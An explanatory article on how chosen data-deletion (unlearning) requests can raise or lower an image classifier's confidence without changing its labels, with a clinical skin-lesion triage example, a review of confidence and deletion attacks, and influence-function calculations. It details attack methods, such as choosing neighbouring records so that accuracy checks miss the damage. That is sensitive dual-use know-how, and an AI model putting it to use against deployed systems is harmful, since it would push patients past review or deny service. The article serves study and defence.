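# How data-deletion requests can corrupt a model's confidence without changing its predictions

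## What are unlearning and predictive uncertainty, and why does confidence matter if the label is right?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects particular training records, usually because the people those records describe have asked an organisation to erase them. Predictive uncertainty is a numerical estimate of how likely a given prediction is to be wrong. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who chooses which records to delete can push an image classifier's confidence up or down on chosen target inputs without changing the predicted labels.

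*Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification* (Islam and Ferdouse, 2026) describes a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. It accepts a prediction only if its confidence is at least 0.7 and its entropy, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over the seven diagnoses, is below 1.0. The remaining cases can go to a dermatologist. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a classifier labels a mole benign at a confidence of 0.82, and the clinic's software closes the case without a doctor. After the operator carries out a batch of deletions, the classifier still labels the mole benign, but at 0.64, so the case goes to a dermatologist. A second patient's lesion was labeled benign at 0.61 before the deletions and would have gone to a dermatologist. It is still labeled benign afterward, but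 at 0.86, so no doctor reviews it.

Software already makes some decisions without a doctor in ordinary care in England. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that evaluates treatments for the National Health Service, describes DERM, a system that reads images of skin lesions after an urgent cancer referral. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway; if it labels the lesion cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reported that DERM goes live this autumn in all 18 NHS trusts in the South East. DERM illustrates what an unreviewed decision means for a patient, but it is not evidence that anyone could attack such a system through deletions, because it routes patients by label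 and NICE describes its algorithm as fixed.

### From the right to erasure to the retrained model

A deletion request is a person's demand, usually under data-protection law, that an organisation erase data about them. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), who present *MUBox*, a test bench for unlearning methods, trace the demand for unlearning to laws in the European Union, California, Canada and China. These laws require service providers to honour such requests, subject to conditions that an operator may check first. Erasing a row from a database is easy, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it is harder, because that influence is spread across millions of numerical weights, none of which belongs to that row alone.

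*A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits Cao and Yang with the first proposal for machine unlearning. Their learning algorithm worked from a small number of sums computed from the training data, so forgetting a record meant updating the sums. Deep neural networks can't be reduced to a few sums, so the obvious remedy is to discard the model and train again without the records that must be removed, which researchers call the forget set. Because the retrained model was never trained on the forget set, researchers use it as the standard for judging methods that need less computation.

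Exact unlearning produces a model with the same distribution as the retrained model. The definition uses a distribution because random starting weights and a random order of examples can make two retrainings differ. Exact unlearning therefore has to produce any given model as often as retraining would. Full retraining meets the definition trivially. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced a faster method called SISA, which splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs. A deletion then requires retraining only the model whose shard held the record. On simple tasks, SISA was 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch for one dataset and 2.45 times faster for another. On the large ImageNet image collection, it was only 1.36 times faster, with a small loss of accuracy.

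Approximate unlearning tries to get close to the retrained model by adjusting the existing weights, which takes much less computation than retraining. Of the 23 methods that Li and colleagues collected, 21 are approximate. Such methods have no guarantee without a proof. Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proof that limits how well anyone could tell the unlearned model apart from the retrained one. Two numbers set this limit. Epsilon caps how much more or less likely any outcome can be with unlearning than with retraining, and delta allows for a small excess beyond that cap.

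We can also use the retrained model to split a shift in confidence into two parts. In the invented case above, the model's confidence for the first patient fell by 18 points, from 0.82 to 0.64. Suppose that retraining without the deleted records would have given 0.75. Then 7 of those points are the retraining change, which comes from the absence of the records. The other 11 are the approximation gap, the difference between the unlearned model and the retrained one. A more faithful unlearning method reduces the approximation gap but doesn't affect the retraining change.

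### Confidence, margin and calibration

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each possible label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The label with the highest score becomes the prediction, and its probability is the confidence. The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores.

With only two labels, benign and malignant, the whole relation fits in one line. Let *m* be the benign score minus the malignant score. The probability of benign is

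$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

At *m* = 3.0 the classifier predicts benign with 95.3% confidence. At *m* = 0.4 it predicts benign with 59.9%. Only when *m* drops below zero does the label flip: at −0.4 the prediction is malignant, again with 59.9%. So the label depends on the sign of *m* alone, and the confidence on its size. A threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a margin of about 0.85. Anything that drags a margin from 3.0 down to between zero and 0.85 changes what happens to the patient and leaves the diagnosis untouched. (Some authors measure the margin on probabilities instead, as *CRS-Triage* (2026), a system for sorting clinical cases, does. On that scale the two benign predictions have margins of 90.5 and 19.7 percentage points.)

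The more labels a model chooses between, the further its confidence can fall before the diagnosis changes. With two labels, the most probable one always has at least half the probability, but with seven it can have just over one seventh, or 14.3%.

Engineers use the same separation for a benign purpose. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one number, which they choose using data held back from training so that the resulting probabilities fit the observed outcomes. Dividing by 7.5 would shrink the margin of 3.0 to 0.4 and every other margin by the same factor. No label would change, so temperature scaling leaves accuracy unaffected, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

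Confidence values are better when they are better calibrated, meaning that they match the model's accuracy more closely. When a calibrated model makes predictions at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. If fewer are right, the model is overconfident, and if more are right, it is underconfident. A highly accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that miscalibration could get worse even as classification error fell.

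The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts *N* predictions into *B* bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number *n* of predictions in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here is the sum for ten invented predictions in two bins.

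| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 60% | 2 | 50% | 10 points | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| 75% to 100% | 6 | 90% | 5 | 83.3% | 6.7 points | 0.6 × 6.7 = 4 |

The ECE is 4 + 4 = 8 percentage points. If the four hesitant predictions rise to an average confidence of 95% and every label stays the same, all ten predictions fall into the upper bin, where the mean confidence is 92% and the accuracy is 70%. The ECE rises to 22 points, while the overall accuracy remains 70%. For comparison, *MedJev* (2026), a model for medical images, has an ECE of 6.18% over 36,286 test examples in fifteen bins.

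When an overconfident prediction and an underconfident one fall in the same bin, their errors can cancel out. The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a benign lesion, the squared difference is 0.002 for the 95.3% prediction and 0.161 for the 59.9% prediction.

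Besides temperature scaling, several other methods aim to make confidence more trustworthy, and Qian and colleagues attacked all of those described here. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, so disagreement among them lowers the confidence. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from a single network by switching off random parts of it at prediction time and averaging over many passes. Islam and Ferdouse use both, with three networks and twenty passes each, so every diagnosis is based on sixty outputs. Isotonic regression corrects confidence after training by fitting a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy, with the sole constraint that the curve never slopes downward.

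Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single label. It uses held-back cases to build sets that contain the true label at a chosen rate, called the coverage, for example 90% of the time. A larger set indicates more uncertainty, so an easy lesion might get a set of one diagnosis and a hard lesion a set of four.

### What a threshold does with the number

A deployed system usually compares the confidence with a threshold, then either accepts the prediction or abstains and refers the case elsewhere. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) presents the classic rule for setting the threshold, which goes back to Chow in 1957. The rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer, and a fixed amount in between to an abstention. If the confidence *p* is the true chance of being right, answering carries an average penalty of 1 − *p*, and the model should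 answer whenever that is less than the penalty for abstaining. Setting the threshold at 0.7 therefore means judging a referral to be three tenths as bad as a mistake.

Even when applied correctly, the rule can lead to the worse choice if *p* is wrong. If a prediction has a 60% chance of being right but the model states 90%, the model's answer is accepted at an average loss of 0.4, when a referral would have had a loss of 0.3. If the true chance is 90% but the model states 60%, the case is referred to a person at a loss of 0.3, when accepting the model's answer would have had an average loss of 0.1.

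Medical systems use variations of this scheme. *CRS-Triage* trains a separate confidence score and defers the case if the score falls below a threshold. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) applies two checks in sequence. Images with too much uncertainty go straight to a radiologist, and the rest get an automatic recommendation only if their probability is clearly high or clearly low. The gain in reliability can be large. *MedJev* is right in 62.33% of all its test cases, but in 92.67% of the 14.4% where it is most confident. The drawback is the number of cases left for people. In Islam and Ferdouse's skin-lesion test, 1,508 images passed both conditions, and the classifier got 96% of them right. Based on the split they describe, the test set held about 2,003 images, so roughly a quarter did not pass.

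Some models' confidence is not useful even before an attack. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found that three general-purpose models were overconfident on skin photographs and stated about the same confidence whether a panel of dermatologists had found a case easy or hard. The paper advises against relying on confidence thresholds in clinics that use these models. Distorting such confidence does little harm. The attack matters most for systems whose confidence has proved somewhat reliable, because an operator can reasonably use it to decide who sees the patient.

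### The harm in each direction

Overconfidence lets cases that need human review skip it. Skipping review does no harm when the diagnosis is correct, but a reasonably calibrated model makes most of its errors on low-confidence predictions, and the attack preserves wrong labels as well as right ones. An attacker can therefore do harm without causing any new mistakes, by raising the model's confidence in an existing mistake that a doctor would have caught.

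How much a doctor catches varies, but NICE estimates that if DERM alone finds 95% of cancers, adding a review by a health professional could raise the figure to around 98%. That would cut missed cancers from five in a hundred to about two. Confidence filters also let errors through when there is no attack. Ten melanomas that the classifier had labelled as ordinary moles passed Islam and Ferdouse's filter.

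Underconfidence causes harm even when the label is right. The mildest harm is a needless referral, which also happens in normal operation. Islam and Ferdouse show a correct diagnosis that their system flagged as uncertain at a confidence of 0.553. One such referral matters little, but many use up the specialist time that automation was supposed to free. Specialists are already scarce, and NICE cites a 2021 count of 659 consultant dermatologists in the English health service and 159 full-time vacancies. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports on a trial in which 8,391 patients went through an autonomous skin-cancer pathway at two hospital sites, saving an estimated 2,851 clinician hours compared with face-to-face care. If a system like this refers low-confidence cases to clinicians, a fall in confidence would reduce that saving.

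Outside medicine, when a model abstains, the applicant may get nothing or have to wait. Rabanser shows that a dishonest model operator can lower confidence for a chosen group of people and so deny them service while appearing cautious, and that overall performance stays high. That operator controls the training. The attacker considered here is in a much weaker position, controlling only some deletion requests, but the applicant sees the same refusal.

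With conformal prediction, underconfidence produces sets that are too large to be useful. A set that lists the right diagnosis along with five others still counts as a success for coverage, but it gives a clinician almost no information. Some systems treat an oversized set as an abstention and refer the case. Qian and colleagues tested the underconfidence version of their attack on conformal prediction using ISIC 2018, a public collection of skin lesion images.

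Testing accuracy alone detects neither harm, because accuracy depends only on the labels, which have not changed. Yet accuracy is the usual check. Li and colleagues measure an unlearned model's usefulness by its accuracy on test data and on the remaining training data. They use output probabilities in a separate test of whether an observer can still tell that the model was trained on the forgotten records. NICE also asks for regular monitoring of DERM to maintain accuracy, and it left its recommendations unchanged when it last reviewed the guidance, in March 2026. Monitoring accuracy is sensible for a system that routes patients by label, but in a clinic that routes them by confidence, it would show no change for either patient in the opening example.

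## Which earlier attacks does this one combine?

The attack that Qian and colleagues published in 2025 combines two earlier kinds of attack. The first distorts a model's confidence without changing its predicted labels, usually by altering the images sent to it. The second uses deletion requests to damage a model, usually so that it predicts wrong labels.

Both lines of work borrow tools from research on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, changed so slightly that a person hardly notices, but the model gives it a different label. To find such a change, the attacker needs the gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to each pixel. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and can calculate the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and must estimate the gradient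 from repeated queries or use the gradient of a similar model.

### Attacks on confidence

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, used these tools to change a model's confidence without changing the predicted label. If the model classifies an image correctly, they nudge the image towards the decision boundary, where two labels tie, which lowers the confidence. If the model is wrong, they nudge the image away from the boundary, which raises the confidence in the mistake. When a nudge changes the label, they try a smaller one, and after enough failures they leave the image unchanged.

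They measured the damage by how well confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones. An operator might accept only the most confident tenth of a model's predictions, or half, or all. Each choice gives an error rate among the accepted predictions, and the average over all possible choices is called the area under the risk-coverage curve. (Coverage here means the share of predictions accepted, not the conformal coverage defined earlier.) A black-box attack on ResNet50, a standard image network, raised this average from 7.0% to 45.7% on the ImageNet collection, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%.

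Two reference values help in reading those figures. If the confidence values were random numbers, the error rate among accepted predictions would on average equal the model's overall error rate *e*, here 24%. If every wrong prediction had higher confidence than every right one, the average over all accepted shares *c* would be

$$\int_0^1 \min\left(1, \frac{e}{c}\right) dc = e + e \ln\frac{1}{e}$$

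which comes to 58.2% for this model. At 45.7%, the confidence was worse than useless, because an operator accepting predictions at random would have let through fewer mistakes. With white-box access, the attack reached 55.5%, close to the worst possible.

The black-box attacker used gradients from ten other ResNet50 networks, which made ResNet50 an easy target. EfficientNetB0, which has a different design, did better, but its average still rose from 6.9% to 30.1%, above its overall error rate of 22.3%. More elaborate estimates of uncertainty gave partial protection. The average for a deep ensemble of five ResNet50 networks rose from 6.4% to 38.1% when the attacker had matching networks to take gradients from, and to 29.1% when the attacker did not. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked Monte Carlo dropout and SelectiveNet, a network that learns during training which cases to reject. On CIFAR-10,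 a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a white-box attack raised one SelectiveNet version's error rate on the images it accepted from 0.67% to 8.29%.

The method's practical weakness is that the attacker has to know the right label for each image, though another accurate model could supply it. Some attackers would not need the label. In Galil and El-Yaniv's example, someone who wants a loan company to fail could raise the model's confidence whenever it approves a loan and lower it whenever it refuses one, whoever the applicant is.

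*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) bases its classification of attacks on this kind of attacker, who ignores whether the prediction is correct. It divides the attacks into two types. Overconfidence attacks undermine integrity, in the security sense, because people rely on output they should have checked. The paper's example is a crowd-counting tool that reports an undercount with false certainty, so the police trust it. Underconfidence attacks undermine availability, because people start to disregard output that was fine.

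They tested only overconfidence. The most effective version of their attack pushed each image towards the label the model already favoured, which raises confidence without changing the label. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall. They then mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes that the model had not been trained on. A system with useful uncertainty estimates should reject the unfamiliar images first, and without an attack this one mostly did. Under a strong enough attack, it rejected the familiar images first.

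The two papers reach different conclusions about ensembles. Galil and El-Yaniv found them harder to attack than a single network, and larger ensembles harder still. Ledda and colleagues found them the least robust of the methods they compared. But Galil and El-Yaniv measured how badly their attack scrambled the ranking of right and wrong answers, while Ledda and colleagues measured how far theirs could reduce the disagreement among the networks. Neither result supports treating an ensemble as a defence in itself.

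*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) made calibration the target. Its attacks raised or lowered a model's confidence and were explicitly required to leave the predicted label unchanged. The most damaging version raised confidence in wrong predictions and lowered it in right ones. For a ResNet-50 network with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the attack increased the ECE, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.052 to 0.496.

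That result comes from the l2 setting, which limits the combined size of all the pixel changes in an image. When Obadinma and colleagues instead limited the largest change to any one pixel, the ECE reached 0.606. They also proved that the maximum ECE for a model with accuracy *q* and *K* possible labels is 1 − *q*/*K*, because the wrong predictions can have a confidence of 1 and the right ones can fall to 1/*K*. For this network the maximum is 0.991, and they attribute the gap to the limited number of attempts per image.

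Underconfidence alone, in the setting that limits each pixel, lowered the network's average confidence from 91.6% to 46.5% and raised its ECE to 0.540. Overconfidence alone raised the average confidence to 99.6%, but the ECE rose only to 0.124 because the network was usually right and already confident, which left little room for the average gap to grow. However, about 12% of the predictions were wrong, and with an average confidence of 99.6% nearly all of those errors would pass any ordinary threshold, so the lower ECE doesn't mean that overconfidence is the milder attack.

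Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For images at about 90% confidence, the attack needed 8.5 queries on average to lower confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it to about 99%. The softmax function accounts for part of this difference. With two labels, lowering confidence from 90% to 80% requires reducing the logit margin from 2.20 to 1.39, while raising it to 99% requires increasing the margin to 4.60, a change about three times as large.

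Keeping the label fixed also limits the attacker. A white-box attack usually does more harm than a black-box one, but here the white-box version reached an ECE of only 0.187. Obadinma and colleagues think this is because the changes that move confidence most also tend to flip the label, so the attack has to discard them. But stopping short of the decision boundary makes an altered image harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, one detector of adversarial examples was 98.0% accurate against the ordinary black-box attack and 50.5% accurate, about chance, against the overconfidence version.

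All of these attackers have to alter the image that the model will classify. In a clinic, they would have to intercept each patient's photograph between the camera and the classifier. Data poisoning avoids this by corrupting the training data, and so the model itself. Obadinma and colleagues describe a 2023 attack by Zeng and co-workers that poisons the training data to make the model highly confident around a chosen input unlike anything it was meant to classify, while leaving the original labels unchanged. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses poisoning to attack the label sets of conformal prediction. A poisoner doesn't need to touch the input later, but has to get harmful records into the training set before training starts.

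### Attacks through deletion requests

An attacker can use deletion requests to change a model after training. What the attacker can achieve, and how easily an operator could refuse the requests, depends largely on which records the attacker may submit: genuine records, records planted earlier, altered copies of genuine records, or records that were never in the training set.

*Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvUA, an attack that aims to make a model easier to fool with adversarial examples. The attacker alters no data and only chooses which genuine training records to delete. According to the paper's review, earlier deletion attacks, including one in a 2023 study of malicious selective forgetting by Zhao and others, focused mainly on crafting altered data.

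The main targets were models that developers had already defended against such attacks with adversarial training. In this method, a developer trains the model on altered images with their correct labels, so that it learns to ignore the alterations. Zhao and colleagues found that these defended models lost robustness even when training records were deleted at random, and that they were more susceptible to malicious deletions than undefended models. They attribute this to robust training's heavy reliance on its data.

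AdvUA removes training records that the model represents as similar to the target image, prioritizing those in the direction an adversarial example would move. This leaves the model with little training data around the target.

Which records are deleted matters a great deal. If *n* training records are drawn independently from one distribution, and each has probability *P* of falling within a given distance of the target, the target has *nP* neighbours on average. Deleting 0.2% of the records at random therefore removes only about 0.2% of the neighbours. An attacker who deletes the same number of records but chooses the neighbours can remove all of them while barely shrinking the training set.

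In the experiments, deleting 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (0.2%) per target was enough for adversarial examples to succeed about 88% of the time. Before the deletions, the target images had withstood alterations of the same size. Random deletion did far worse, and deleting the images nearest to the target, regardless of direction, did only slightly better than random.

AdvUA also worked when the operator used SISA. After 50 deletions, one type of adversarial example succeeded about 66% of the time. SISA is an exact unlearning method, so careless approximation cannot explain that result. Zhao and colleagues also attacked a model that the attacker could not inspect, an undefended ImageNet network called DenseNet-121. They chose the deletions using a substitute model, and 30 deletions raised the success rate from 61% to 96%.

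The most generous assumption in the main experiments is that the attacker can request the deletion of any training record. Real people can request deletion only of their own records, so an attacker would need to have contributed many records, control many accounts or persuade others to join in, and the records available would have to include useful neighbours of the target. AdvUA also requires someone to alter the target image after the deletions. The paper allows for deletions so harmful that the model misclassifies the unaltered image, but its main results measure the combined effect of deletion and alteration. It did not measure confidence.

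In an attack called camouflaged poisoning, the attacker plants records in the training data so that deleting some of them later causes wrong predictions on chosen inputs. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this attacker has to know a lot, including the training procedure, the training data and the model's internals. Another early attack perturbs records so that removing them later takes more computation. Unlike AdvUA, planting records gives the operator a chance to catch the harmful ones through any checks it runs on incoming data.

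**Altered copies.** Hu and colleagues studied a different setup, where a company trains a model and hands it to a cloud service that runs it for customers. The service has the model and some test data, but not the training data. A user who asks it to forget some records has to upload them, and the service cannot compare the upload with the originals, so a dishonest user can submit altered copies.

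The simplest version blends two images, for example a faint cat into a photograph of an aeroplane, so that the model also forgets something about cats. Using 400 blended images lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on cats by only 1.4 points at most, and the method had no effect on two other image collections, CIFAR-100 and STL-10.

In a more effective version, the user makes small changes to each image before uploading it so that it lies close to the decision boundary. This requires only black-box access, because the service returns a probability for every label, and the user can tell from those probabilities which changes bring the image nearer to the boundary. Images near the boundary have more influence on where it lies, so unlearning them shifts the boundary further. The changes are hardly visible to people.

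The experiment compared altered deletion with honest deletion of the same records, which separates the attack's effect from the ordinary loss of accuracy in unlearning. Before any deletion, the CIFAR-10 model classified 87.8% of aeroplanes correctly. When the user honestly submitted 400 aeroplane images, a tenth of the training data for that class, accuracy fell by about 6 points to 81.7%. When the user instead submitted altered copies of the same images, it fell to about 29.5%, about 52 points lower than with honest deletion.

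With 2,000 altered copies, the user could also influence which wrong label the model gave. Before deletion, the model correctly recognised 878 aeroplanes in the test set. After an attack aimed at the cat label, it classified 378 of them as cats, compared with 5 after honest deletion.

The damage varied across data and models. Overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.3% after honest deletion and 73.5% after altered deletion, but on CIFAR-100 the difference was only 0.4 points. All these results come from approximate methods that work on the uploaded data. An operator who kept the training set and retrained after removing the stored originals would never use the altered pixels.

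This attack is also much easier to notice than one on confidence. Hu and colleagues assume that the service checks accuracy on its test data, possibly class by class, and a class whose accuracy drops from 88% to 30% would stand out immediately.

In *Unlearn and Burn*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, the attacker tries to destroy a model's accuracy by asking the operator to delete records that were never in the training set and have no connection to it. An altered copy is also absent from the training set, but it looks enough like a genuine record that it would pass a loose comparison.

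Other research has improved the attacker's search instead of extending what the attacker may submit. In *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier attacks fix their targets in advance, are slow when there are many attack requests, and give unstable results. The results are unstable because a neural network's loss, the quantity that training minimises, has many low points as the weights vary, and a search can settle in a poor one. Their method, DDPA, looks for regions where the loss is close to a single bowl shape. It then covers as much of the space of possible weights as it can with a regular simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle. If such methods prove reliable, an attacker could choose targets later and handle more of them, which would weaken any defence that depends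 on the search being difficult.

### Why genuine records are the hardest to refuse

An operator who still has the training data can look up each record in a request. A record that was never in the data will have no match, and an altered copy will differ from the stored original. A planted record will match, but the attacker had to get it past the checks on incoming data, and it may still look odd.

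A genuine record passes all of these comparisons because the person really supplied it, it is identical to the stored copy, and an honest person might ask for the same deletion for ordinary reasons. The harm comes from the combination of records the attacker chooses, not from any single record. To detect it, the operator would have to work out how the model would behave without those records. Filters on requests can narrow the attacker's options, but checking that records are authentic does not limit which ones the attacker can choose.

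Qian and colleagues combined the two kinds of attack. Their attacker submits deletion requests for genuine records, as in AdvUA, and raises or lowers the model's confidence without changing its predicted labels, as in *Calibration Attacks*. The attacker doesn't have to intercept a patient's photograph, because the changed model gives the wrong confidence on the original image.

Deleting records gives an attacker much less control than altering images does. Thousands of pixels can be adjusted separately for each image, but an attacker has only a limited number of records to delete, and every deletion changes the one model that serves all inputs. An ECE of 0.496 from altered images is therefore weak evidence of how far deletions could move it.

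The deletion experiments by Zhao and colleagues and Hu and colleagues counted correct labels or successful attacks. They used image classifiers, apart from one small test on flower measurements. None of the deletion experiments described here measured a language model's confidence.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Goal | Do labels change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galil and El-Yaniv | Inputs | Make the model surer of its mistakes than of its right answers | No |
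| Ledda and colleagues | Inputs | Make the model look certain | Not in the tests on familiar images |
| Obadinma and colleagues | Inputs | Raise or lower confidence | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Choice of genuine records to delete, plus inputs | Make the model easier to fool | Yes, on altered inputs |
| Camouflaged poisoning | Records planted before training, then deleted | Cause errors on chosen inputs | Yes |
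| Hu and colleagues | Altered copies submitted for deletion | Ruin accuracy, mainly on one class | Yes |
| *Unlearn and Burn* | Deletion requests for records never used in training | Destroy accuracy | Yes |
| Qian and colleagues | Choice of genuine records to delete | Raise or lower confidence on target inputs | No |

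## How can deleting records change confidence and leave the label alone?

Training chooses the weights that best fit all the records. If an operator removes one record and retrains, the weights change slightly, which changes the model's score for every input. A prediction with a large margin keeps its label through many such deletions, but each one changes its confidence. In logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs probabilities, a short formula approximates the size of each change.

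### The effect of one deletion

Suppose each record has a list of numbers *x*, called its features, and a label *y*, which is 1 for benign and 0 for malignant. The model has one weight per feature, and θ is the list of weights. To score an input, the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. The sum is the logit *m* from the two-label formula earlier, and it determines the probability *p* that the input is benign.

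The loss for one record is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Its gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, is (*p* − *y*)*x*. Training ends at the weights where the average loss is lowest, which is where the gradients of all *n* records add up to zero. Removing one record changes that sum, so the weights have to move until the remaining gradients add up to zero again.

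How far they move depends on the curvature of the average loss, which a matrix called the Hessian, *H*, describes for every pair of weights. Where the loss curves steeply, a small move restores the balance. Where it is nearly flat, the weights have to travel further. To get the change in the weights, we divide the missing gradient by the curvature, which for a matrix means multiplying by its inverse. With the subscript *f* for the deleted record:

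$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}(p_f-y_f)\,x_f$$

Now take a query, meaning any input whose confidence interests us, and mark it with the subscript *q*. Multiplying its features by the change in the weights gives the change in its logit:

$$\Delta m_q \approx \frac{1}{n}\;\underbrace{(p_f-y_f)}_{\text{error}}\;\underbrace{x_q^{\top}H^{-1}x_f}_{\text{overlap}}$$

The raised T means that we multiply matching entries and add the products. Koh and Liang (2017) brought this calculation from robust statistics into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. When they deleted single images of handwritten digits and retrained a logistic regression model, the loss on a test image changed by about the predicted amount.

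The factor 1/*n* is the record's share of the training set. The error is the original model's mistake on the deleted record: negative for a benign record, positive for a malignant one, and close to zero for a record the model fits well. Records the model fits badly therefore have more influence. The overlap measures how similar the query and the deleted record are, adjusted for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other records. If many other records constrain the same combination of weights, deleting this one has little effect.

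If the model labels the query benign, deleting a similar benign record lowers its confidence, and deleting a similar malignant record raises it. If the model labels the query malignant, these effects are reversed. Deleting a record that has almost no overlap with the query barely changes the confidence, whatever the record's label. With more than two labels, the same reasoning applies to the margin between the two highest logits.

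"Similar" has to mean similar after the adjustment by *H*. Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and many of the training 7s made the model less sure that a test image was a 7. Deleting one of them would raise the model's confidence, although it has the same label. A plain comparison of pixels misses this effect. Pixel values are never negative, so the overlap between any two images is positive or zero, and every training 7 appears to support the prediction.

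The sign in the formula also causes confusion. Koh and Liang calculate the effect of giving a record slightly more weight, which puts a minus sign in front of the Hessian. Deletion changes the record's weight by −1/*n*, so the two minus signs cancel. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, print the minus sign for deletion. Taken literally, their formula would move the model's parameters as if the record counted for more. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reports a score whose positive values mean that deletion would lower the confidence, so readers have to check each paper's convention before comparing signs.

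### A worked example

Suppose a model with 1,000 training records labels a mole benign with a logit of 3.0. An attacker deletes benign records, each of which has an overlap of 325 with the mole and a 0.6 probability of being benign according to the model. Assuming every deletion has the same effect, each one changes the mole's logit by (1/1,000) × (0.6 − 1) × 325 = −0.13.

| Deletions | Logit | Label | Confidence | Result at a threshold of 0.7 |
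|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | Benign | 95.3% | Accepted |
| 10 | 1.70 | Benign | 84.6% | Accepted |
| 16 | 0.92 | Benign | 71.5% | Accepted |
| 17 | 0.79 | Benign | 68.8% | Referred |
| 20 | 0.40 | Benign | 59.9% | Referred |
| 23 | 0.01 | Benign | 50.2% | Referred |
| 24 | −0.12 | Malignant | 53.0% | Referred |

After 17 to 23 deletions, the diagnosis stays the same, but the clinic refers a case it would otherwise have closed. The 24th deletion changes the diagnosis.

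An attacker who wants overconfidence has no such limit, because raising the logit of a benign prediction moves it away from zero. In the opening example, the second patient's confidence rose from 0.61 to 0.86. With two labels, that is a rise of 1.37 in the logit, which takes eleven deletions at 0.13 each. Other patients' labels can still change by accident, because each deletion also moves their logits and can push one that was already close to zero across it.

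In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) looked for the smallest set of training records whose deletion would flip a prediction. They used logistic regression on five text-classification tasks, with either word counts or features from the language model BERT. For film reviews, their method found such a set for almost 80% of the test cases. The sets averaged 151 records with word counts and 303 with BERT features, but for many test cases a few tens of records were enough. In one case, deleting a single negative review would have reversed the prediction for another review that shared some of its vocabulary. For essay grading, the method found a set only about 10% of the time.

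Deleting some of these small sets would have flipped predictions that the model made with high confidence, so confidence alone does not show how many deletions it would take to flip a prediction. Lowering the confidence should usually take fewer deletions than flipping the label, because the logit shrinks toward zero before it changes sign. The estimates were not always right. For tweets with BERT features, the method found a set for 90% of test cases, but retraining flipped the prediction in only 68%.

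### Why chosen deletions add up

To a first approximation, deleting several records changes a logit by the sum of their separate effects. Deleting some records raises the logit and deleting others lowers it. A random batch contains both kinds, so their effects mostly cancel out. Across all *n* records, the effects on any query add up to zero because the records' gradients do. (If training also penalises large weights, the sum is not exactly zero.)

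Suppose the effects of all 1,000 records in the worked example have a standard deviation of 0.03. Deleting twenty records at random would then typically shift the logit by √20 × 0.03, or about 0.13, in either direction. An attacker who deletes the twenty records chosen in the example shifts it by 2.6, about twenty times as much.

Random deletions also become less harmful as the training set grows, but chosen ones may not. If someone deletes a fixed percentage of the records, the number of deletions grows in proportion to *n*, while the effect of each shrinks as 1/*n*. The total effect therefore stays about the same if the deletions are chosen to push in the same direction. For random deletions, the typical total effect shrinks as 1/√*n*. A larger training set therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the same share of the records, although the attacker needs to control more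 of them.

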